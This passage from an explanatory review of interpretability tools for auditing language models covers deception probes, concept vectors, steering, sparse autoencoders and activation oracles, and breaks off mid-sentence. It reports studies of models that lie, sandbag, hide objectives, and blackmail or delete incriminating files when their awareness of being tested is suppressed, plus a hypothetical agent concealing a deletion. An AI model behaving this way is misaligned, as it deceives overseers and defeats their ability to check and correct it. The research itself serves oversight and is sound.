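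They tested this on five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. The restricted probes did better than ordinary ones on most combinations of training and test dataset, but sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset. We would expect this if the restriction removes shortcuts. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar results.

The method worked less well on a larger model. Al Zami and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and got an average AUROC of 0.639 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes. They had more success with a single direction, the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest characters, after adding ten characters who tell the truth or lie about whether they know something. This direction scored 0.916 on Llama and also beat ordinary probes on Mistral and Gemma. On Qwen it scored 0.453, below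 the ordinary probes' 0.559, and getting Qwen to play its roles more convincingly did not solve the problem.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a more direct search. The researchers trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them a model either reports on its own insider trading or is asked to confirm it, and in the third it deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. They looked for a small set of principal components from the role-play data that would make the probe work better elsewhere:

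| Test dataset | Ordinary probe | Components chosen using labels from the test dataset | Components chosen from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the remaining dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little to improve. In every case, the researchers fitted the probe's weights to role-play data alone. The role-play data therefore contained directions that would have worked on the other datasets, but ordinary training did not favour them. To find such directions without labels from the test dataset, the researchers had a language model read the replies at both ends of each component, describe the contrast and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. This recovered 78 per cent of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25 per cent on sandbagging. The descriptions come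 from extreme examples, so they have the same weaknesses as dataset examples, but here researchers can check them against labelled data.

### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The dataset of hazardous questions allows an unusually strict test because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest answer. Al Zami and colleagues first tried a direction built only from their ten new characters. It flagged 88 per cent of Llama's lies, but also 95 per cent of honest statements that the model did not know the answer, so it was mostly detecting the words "I do not know".

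They then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Their three main directions based on characters had AUROCs of 0.712 to 0.721. These are above 0.5, but the best 2.5 per cent of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. Random directions can do this well probably because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, so their activations differ for reasons unrelated to lying.

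To look for knowledge directly, the researchers used 120 questions written by Claude Opus. The model under test could answer 60, and nobody could answer the other 60, which asked for details such as unrecorded facts about real places. The researchers put the same denial after every question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations as a direction. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the range of scores from random directions. It narrowly passed the same test on Qwen but failed on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies.

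Even this result is not conclusive, because known and unknowable questions also differ in subject and form. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well on Llama's identical replies, with an AUROC of 0.779, so it evidently picked up more than the wording of the reply. But controlling the wording showed that a direction with excellent average scores could be useless for detecting the particular lie an auditor cares about.

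### Narrow training data or no single feature

These failures have two possible explanations. Models may represent deception in a consistent way that probes miss because their training data allow shortcuts, in which case better data would solve the problem. Or there may be no single feature to find, and so no reason to expect a probe for one kind of deception to detect another.

Several results support the first reading. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes directly on each of their ten datasets, nine reached an AUROC of at least 0.993, so the activations contain enough information. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, probes trained on several datasets together averaged 0.850 on the dataset held out of training, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Excluding the dataset of hazardous questions raised the average to 0.915, so training on several datasets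 helped less with that kind of lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes work very well on models trained to hide a goal, a setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. They credit both their varied training data and their more flexible probes, so it is unclear how much the data alone would have achieved.

Kumar's results are better evidence for the second reading. In the largest Gemma model, probes trained on one dataset rarely worked on another:

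| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test dataset did not help overall. Kumar also argues that deception cannot be represented along one direction, because a probe limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That argument is weaker, because the direction along which activations vary most need not be the one that best separates lies from honest replies. An ordinary linear probe also uses just one direction, and it scored almost perfectly within a dataset. The table shows that the right direction differs between datasets, but not whether the difference comes from deception itself or from shortcuts in each dataset.

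Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, explain why a single deception feature might not exist. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and goals, whereas a probe measures part of its computation. Sometimes the two correspond, as in some models where a particular direction reliably triggers refusal. But a belief or goal might depend on a combination of simpler states, the model might compute it in several different ways, or it might have no separate representation at all. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can prefer one move to another without any part of it storing that preference.

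The evidence so far falls somewhere between the two readings. Natarajan and colleagues found that the scores of six probes, for types of deception as different as forgery and white lies, were highly correlated (0.84 to 0.97), while their probe for counterfeiting behaved differently from the rest. The search for transferable components chose between 7 and 14 for each of the three test datasets, but only five helped on more than one dataset. Different kinds of deception apparently share part of what distinguishes them from honesty, and a probe trained on varied data can combine several partial signals even if no single feature underlies them.

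If deception is a combination of simpler states, researchers may do better to look for its parts. Angelou and Smith suggest studying abilities that strategic deception requires, such as representing what the user believes. The knowledge direction, a small example of this approach, estimates whether the model knows an answer, and the reply shows whether the model has denied knowing it. Together these would reveal when the model says something it knows is false, but not why.

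Better data can't show whether a probe detects intent to deceive unless someone can label that intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset, the most varied so far, labels statements that a model knows to be false, so even a perfect probe trained on it might flag an actor's lines and miss a true statement meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues think that agents may eventually provide clearer examples, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent deletes a file, restores an old copy to hide the deletion and then reports that nothing happened, the restored copy is evidence of what it was trying to do. Researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that the agent restored the copy by reflex, for instance by checking whether it does the same when the user already knows about the deletion.

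## Testing whether a model uses a concept

Even a probe that detected intent to deceive would show only that a model's activations carry information about that intent. An auditor also needs to know whether the information affects what the model does. To find out, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### How information can be readable but unused

Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, (a, b), and the rest of the network computes the output as 3a. If b is 1 whenever the prompt is a safety test and 0 otherwise, a probe on b detects tests perfectly. But changing b from 1 to 0 during a test doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on a.

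Real networks, too, can carry information that they don't use for the behaviour in question. A layer may hold details of the input that later layers ignore or use for something else. For example, a language model might represent whether a text is fiction in order to predict its style, without treating requests in fictional settings any differently. Such information can still predict the output. If a and b always rise together, the output is high whenever b is high, although only a influences the output.

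Researchers can test causally whether the model uses b by changing b, leaving a alone and observing the output. They either calculate the effect of a very small change or make a larger one while the model runs, as Hilton and colleagues did when they removed the buzzsaw feature from their CoinRun agent. A probe's accuracy or a correlation with behaviour would not show that b is unused.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

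Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method based on very small changes, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to a concept that the user chooses, such as whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs.
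2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer and fit a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples and scaled to length 1.
3. For each image x of the class, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activation moves along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the layer's activation and h is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into the class score.
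4. Count the images for which S(x) is positive and divide by the number of images in the class. The result is the TCAV score.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the class has four images:

| Gradient of the class score | Calculation | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |
| (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.8 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) | −0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.7 |

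Two of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5. Moving towards the concept raises the class score for half of the images and lowers it for the other half, so the concept has no consistent influence on the class. It may still strongly affect individual images, such as the second and fourth here. Four derivatives of 0.001 would give a score of 1, because the method counts positive derivatives regardless of their size. Another version averages the derivatives, which gives 0.075 in this example.

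A single high score means little, because any set of images produces a vector. If all the images in a class have nearly the same gradient, even a meaningless vector will score close to 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect if the concept had no consistent influence. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for "zebra" but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

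### What TCAV found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of huskies for dogsleds. Others revealed biases, including a strong influence of the concept "female" on the class "apron". Using only 30 photographs per concept, they also confirmed that arms mattered for "dumbbell", as DeepDream's pictures had suggested. Arms mattered more than any other concept tested.

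The TCAV paper also tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The model often graded mild disease as moderate, and TCAV showed that its "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on the image. The caption always named the right class for one network, while random words replaced some of the captions for the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each one relied on the picture itself.

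All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, even the one whose training captions were always correct. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns, but fifty people who looked at attribution maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

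### Criticisms of TCAV

A concept vector can represent something other than the intended concept, because many concepts can fit the same examples. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three closest matches showed pinstripes, which they think may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear. If a class were sensitive to this vector, the network might be responding to formal clothing. Repeating the test 500 times would not reveal this, because the repetitions change the random photographs but not the concept examples. A vector made from examples of deception could have the same problem.

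The t-test can also detect effects too small to matter. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the test statistic is 0.02 / (0.1/√500), or about 4.5. That is highly significant, but the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the images.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes adversarial attacks that can make an irrelevant concept appear important in TCAV and similar tools. In an audit, a developer who supplied the examples could influence the result, because the concept vector depends entirely on them.

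Finally, a derivative measures the effect of only a very small change, so it has the same weakness as the gradients behind attribution maps when a score has levelled off. Measuring the effect of a larger change requires running the model with altered activations.

### Steering, doses and controls

Steering makes this larger change by adding a multiple of a concept vector to the model's activations, usually at every token:

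h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the concept vector and α is the dose. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. Researchers often set the dose relative to the average length of the activations. If v has length 1 and the average activation has length 100, a dose of 0.1 times that average moves every activation by 10.

Suppressing a direction v by subtracting it differs from removing it. If an activation has a component of 3 along v, removal sets that component to 0, while subtracting 10 makes it −7. A value of −7 may represent the opposite of the concept rather than just its absence. For example, subtracting enough of a vector that runs from "real" to "fictional" would push the model towards treating the situation as real.

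A steering vector that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large makes the model produce nonsense. Sizes in between can still impair the model slightly, which is a problem for safety experiments because an impaired model might stop refusing harmful requests. To detect this, researchers steer with random vectors of the same size, which should have little effect if the concept is responsible for the change in behaviour. They also check that unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, survive.

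An experiment that passes both controls is evidence that moving activations along this direction changes the behaviour for reasons other than general damage, at the strength and in the situations tested. It doesn't show that the direction is labelled correctly, or that it causes the behaviour when the model runs without steering.

### Steering a model's character

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted directions from descriptions of character traits, such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts, and used them to monitor and steer language models. The directions could also detect shifts in behaviour after further training, and the paper proposed steering during training to prevent such shifts. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods to study the helpful character that chat models have by default.

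Lu and colleagues had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 answers, and another model identified the answers in which the first had not taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's default answers. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

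To test its effects, they chose 50 roles, such as lawyer, that models normally adopt while still calling themselves AI. When they steered models away from the Assistant end, the models more often became the character completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that developed it, but under steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

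They then used 1,100 prompts in which a model had to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the request came without the character. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful responses, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than refusing. Steering the other way increased harmful responses only slightly.

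Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its position along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With v = (1, 0) and a threshold of τ = 2, the activation (−1, 5) becomes (2, 5), while (3, 5) stays the same. The threshold was set using 912,000 responses and was close to the average for a model's default answers. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores did not fall on four tests covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

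The ability tests make general damage an unlikely explanation, at least for capping. However, the researchers chose the layers and threshold using results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The paper's main text also reports no comparison with random vectors of equal size. Such a comparison would help show how much of the improvement is specific to the axis.

The label "Assistant" is also approximate. When Lu and colleagues steered models that had not yet been trained as assistants along the same direction, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. The axis seems to build on helpful human characters that models have already learned from text.

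### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Developers have used steering to study awareness of being tested more directly than any other safety-relevant concept. Suppressing a model's representations of being tested might show how it would behave if it did not recognise a test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment with 14 vectors that seemed related to this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting sentences. In one pair, one sentence described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as talking with a user.

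The researchers used 100 scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the vectors made it mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of scenarios, though for most vectors the rate was 5 per cent or less. Steering with ten random features from the sparse autoencoder produced no misbehaviour.

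The control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of this size would have had the same effect. But its size was matched only to the sparse-autoencoder features, because Anthropic did not standardise the lengths of the sentence-based vectors. Small differences are also uncertain with 100 scenarios. A model that misbehaved in 3 per cent of such scenarios would still have about a 5 per cent chance of showing no cases in 100 independent trials.

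Suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few of 50 trials in scenarios about sabotaging research, but never in scenarios about financial crime. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, did without steering (about 11 per cent in the original 100 scenarios). Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was also better behaved than earlier models for other reasons.

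Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with some changes. In addition to fixed scenarios, it used automated audits, in which another model sets up a situation and scores the response:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Adjusted for each experiment | 0.25 of the average activation length | 0.1 of the average activation length |
| Control | Random sparse-autoencoder features | Random sparse-autoencoder features | Vectors from pairs of neutral sentences |
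| Effect in automated audits | Several vectors increased misbehaviour, the strongest well beyond the controls | A modest increase, with weaker but similar effects from the controls | A moderate increase from one vector, with much smaller effects from the others and the controls |
| Effect in fixed scenarios | Up to 8–9% misbehaviour | Slightly more blackmail, no change in the other two tests | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |

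Anthropic removed parts of Opus 4.5's training that it suspected of encouraging the model to look for tests. It judged that awareness of being tested influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than it influenced Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is rough, because the vectors and tests differed.

For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic built its controls from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These controls help separate the effect of a contrast about testing from the effect of any contrast between two similar sentences. Suppressing the vector that distinguishes testing from conversation mainly made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from its operator.

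The researchers also looked for sandbagging in both Opus models. They suppressed directions for refusal and for awareness of being tested, then gave the models biology questions. If the models had been hiding their knowledge, their scores might have risen, but they barely changed. The result also suggests that this amount of suppression did not seriously damage the models' ability to answer technical questions.

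Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports another version of the experiment, in which suppressing the representations increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent Claude models. The effect therefore did not keep weakening after Opus 4.5.

### Whether steering creates unnatural activations

A steered model may have activations that no real input would produce. Its behaviour might then be weak evidence about the unsteered model, just as an optimised image can excite a unit in ways that photographs never do. The mystical prose from Llama and Gemma is probably an example. In one scenario, a steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, although it normally reasons about such a choice when it misbehaves. Anthropic could not rule out that steering had impaired its reasoning. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributed some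 of the increase in misbehaviour to steering itself, because steering with random features had similar effects.

Random controls help to estimate the size of this problem, and small doses reduce it. Activation capping reduces it further by moving an activation only as far as a value that is common in ordinary use. But that value can still be unusual in combination with the rest of the model's state. For example, a model that is playing a criminal while its position on the Assistant Axis is that of a helpful assistant may be in a state that rarely occurs naturally. Copying activations from one real input to another, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements, also uses values that occur naturally but can combine them in unusual ways. TCAV avoids the problem by taking its derivatives at activations from real inputs, but it can't show what a large change would do.

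### Whether the direction normally causes the behaviour

Steering can show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it usually does. A fire alarm can empty an office, but people usually leave because the working day is over. To test whether a direction matters in ordinary use, researchers can check whether natural variation along it predicts the model's behaviour.

Anthropic ran such a test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, using ten responses to each of its 100 scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features for awareness of being tested predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. One of these features had become more active in such scenarios during training, and suppressing it led to more misbehaviour. These results suggest that the feature contributed somewhat to the model's improvement, but that most of the variation in its behaviour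 had other causes.

Lu and colleagues found a somewhat stronger relationship. They had Qwen play a role in one message, then sent it a harmful request in the next. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often it complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant seems to make harmful behaviour possible, while other features of the character help determine whether it happens.

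A direction may also combine several concepts. If a vector for awareness of being tested also contained some of what makes a model behave ethically, suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even if the model's behaviour did not depend on whether it was being tested. Anthropic considers this less likely because its contrasting sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour. But a model might use the same representation of suspicion to recognise both a contrived test and a dishonest user.

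Anthropic raised the related possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, even in real conversations. If so, the experiment would overstate the danger in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* suggested that this should not be very difficult to test. One way would be to suppress the vector during realistic requests that the unsteered model had already treated as genuine. If the model still became more willing to help with misuse, the vector would affect more than the model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

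### What suppression leaves behind

A model may represent the same information in several directions, as the CoinRun agent apparently did with buzzsaws, so suppressing one of them may have little effect. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that still behaves well after one direction for recognising tests is suppressed may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or may still recognise the test in some other way.

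Researchers can address this by measuring how much awareness of being tested remains. They can't rely only on what the model writes, because a model may suspect a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response to a blackmail scenario, and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the descriptions suggested it.

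Suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of a test. Unspoken awareness, as measured by the oracle, also fell substantially but remained fairly common. The measure may be too sensitive, because one mistaken description out of 50 is enough to count as awareness, but the result is still a reason not to read too much into the near absence of blackmail. Suppressing more directions at once might remove more awareness, but it would also move the activations further from their normal values.

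## Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

An auditor can build a probe or a concept vector only for a concept they have already thought of. If a model has learned to flatter whoever grades it, and nobody has considered that possibility, nobody will have collected the examples needed to detect it. Feature visualisation does not have this restriction. Mordvintsev and colleagues found arms attached to the dumbbells in their visualisations without looking for them.

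Two kinds of method are now used to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Sparse autoencoders break activations into learned features, which someone then labels. Newer methods use a language model to describe activations in words.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of another model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, f, most of which are 0. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

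f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is the strength of that feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ.

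Suppose activations have two numbers and the decoder has three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Both versions rebuild it perfectly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first version and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the version with one feature. The example also has three features for two units, whereas principal component analysis could give at most two.

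None of this requires labels, but the loss measures only how short and accurate the descriptions are, so the features can divide up a concept in unhelpful ways. Suppose a model represents both lying in general and lying about backups. Every lie about a backup is a lie, so a single feature for backup lies can cover both, which makes the description shorter than if two features were active. The general feature may then not activate when the lie concerns a backup, a problem known as feature absorption. Someone reading the general feature's examples would see only lies, with no sign that a whole category was missing.

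Nobody has a list of the features a real language model uses, so it is hard to measure how many of them a sparse autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data generated from known features. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may be easier or harder to break down than this artificial data, but the result is a good reason not to treat learned features as an inventory of what a model represents.

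### How features get their labels

A learned feature comes with a number, not a name. A person can label it by reading the text that activates it most, but a large autoencoder has far too many features for that, so a language model usually does the work. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard procedure:

1. Show a language model the passages that most activate the feature, some passages from each lower level of activation, and some random passages that don't activate it.
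2. Ask the model to describe the kind of text that activates the feature.
3. Give it new passages and ask it to use the description to estimate how strongly each one activates the feature.
4. Score the description by how well the estimated ranking matches the real one.

This is better than looking at the top nine examples, because it covers the whole range of activation and tests the label on new text. But the label is still a guess about what some passages have in common, so it has the same weaknesses as dataset examples. For instance, it can be hard to tell a feature for lies from one for the vocabulary of lying. Smith and colleagues also report that small activations often don't seem interpretable.

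Average scores can also make a set of features look more readable than it is. Suppose 990 of 1,000 features have clear labels but each is active on only one token in 1,000, while the other ten are unreadable and each is active on half of all tokens. The set is 99 per cent readable if every feature counts equally, but on a typical token about five unreadable features are active for every readable one. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

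### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. It had not been obvious that the method would work on a commercial model. Besides the features for bomb-making and the goals of AI systems, the paper lists several connected with sycophancy, including features for sycophantic praise, sarcastic praise and expressions of empathy such as "yeah, me too".

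The method was attractive for safety work because nobody had to collect examples of flattery to obtain these features. However, a feature's top examples may not justify its label. "What a brilliant plan" can be sincere, flattering or sarcastic, so a feature that responds to gushing language would have much the same top examples as one that responds to insincerity.

### A test on harmful requests

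Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of recognising harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B because they expected it to favour sparse features. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation, so it should work better on unfamiliar requests.

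The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, meaning text intended to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others gave the model a harmless task involving harmful text, such as counting its words. The test for distribution shift had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating harmful text in capitals. A probe that only reacted to alarming words would fail on these.

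| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activation | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC above 0.999 |
| Best single sparse feature | Could not fit even the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 sparse features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The researchers had expected the opposite result. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The gap exists partly because the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers fitted linear probes to the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

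Smith and colleagues could not determine the main cause. Gemma may have no separate concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many other concepts, or Gemma may have one that the autoencoder failed to learn. Either way, the activations carried nearly perfect information about harmful intent, but no single feature captured it. An auditor reading the feature labels one by one could easily have thought that the model did not represent harmful intent.

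*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on many more datasets and also found no consistent advantage for sparse features. Smith and colleagues cite a similar result for deception from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The DeepMind team gave this line of research lower priority but continued to use the tools.

The team had found one use for sparse autoencoders that comes closer to discovery. In an early version of the dataset, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Nobody had noticed that the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team removed this and similar flaws before training the final probes, so the sparse features contributed to the linear probe's success. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found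 such flaws with simpler methods, for instance by reading the text that a linear probe scored highest.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Sparse autoencoders are not mainly for detecting named concepts, and a feature that detects one poorly could still give an auditor the right idea. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) introduced a test for this called an auditing game. Researchers train a model to have a behaviour or aim that it won't reveal when asked, and auditors who don't know the secret try to uncover it.

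Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version in which a single hidden motivation was behind dozens of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor had to identify that motivation, not just spot the habits.

Some interpretability tools let auditors win in the earlier experiments. Smith and colleagues knew of this work when they published their negative results, and they named auditing and investigating puzzling behaviour among the more promising uses of sparse autoencoders. But Anthropic explains that the successful tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. An outside auditor may not have the training data. Even a developer who has it may find that the relevant text is extremely rare, or that no particular text is responsible.

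### Training a model to answer questions about activations

An expert still has to interpret a list of labelled features. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more direct approach, in which a language model takes activations as input and answers questions about them. They generated conversations in which an assistant followed an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. They recorded the activations and paired them with questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" and answers based on the instruction. Then they fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, to give those answers from the activations and the question.

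Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened the training. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets and a task of predicting the words just before or after a stretch of activations, which needs no human labels. In all, the oracle saw about a million examples. To feed it an activation v, they put a placeholder in the prompt and changed the oracle's own activation h at that position:

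h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives the added vector the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), which has length 5, v is doubled to (6, 8) before the oracle receives it.

One test of the oracle used 20 models, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompt. The oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used activations. On another task, in which a model secretly followed coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

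Other researchers had suggested that such decoders only reconstruct the text behind the activations and answer from that, a process they called text inversion. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent for openly available models, and accuracy reached 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Most answers were still wrong, but the name alone could not have supplied the correct ones, so the oracles evidently drew on information that was not in the text.

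These tests also gave the oracle an advantage, because Karvonen and colleagues trained it on the model from before the secret was added, and an auditor may not have that earlier version. They acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and that they did not train it to express uncertainty.

### Fluent answers that ignore the activations

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on models with no planted secrets. Nearly half the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as a statement that the model was "uncertain about its calculations" during a mathematics problem. More specific answers were sometimes made up. For example, while a model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

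Their best experiment tested whether the oracle was responding to the model's state or only to the text. They gave the model either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, then inserted the same words into its reasoning both times. The oracle received the activations for those words and judged whether information was missing. Its verdict was the same for both versions of the problem in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information for 59 per cent of the complete problems.

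An oracle can answer correctly without using the activations it is given. In a test on politically censored facts, Jakkli and colleagues got comparable or better answers when they gave the oracle no activations at all, because it had learned the same facts in its own training. Any auditor can run the oracle without activations as a simple control.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, responded with better training data. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The new oracles were less vague and made things up less often, but they still did so frequently.

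They also argued that near-chance results on sycophancy understated the original oracles' ability, because the oracles tended to answer "No" to everything. On one such task, accuracy was 0.50, but the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. This may not explain the earlier result, since Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60, and the tasks differed.

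A simple way to remove many of the oracle's invented answers is to ask the same question repeatedly. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers for each case of the secret-word task and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, precision rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent. Only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold, so the filter also discarded about three fifths of the correct answers. Filtering by agreement also can't remove errors that the oracle makes consistently. In one of Jakkli and colleagues' tests, it predicted "10" or "12" for arithmetic problems whose answers ranged from −8369 to 2408.

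### Words a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, avoids training a describer. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later:

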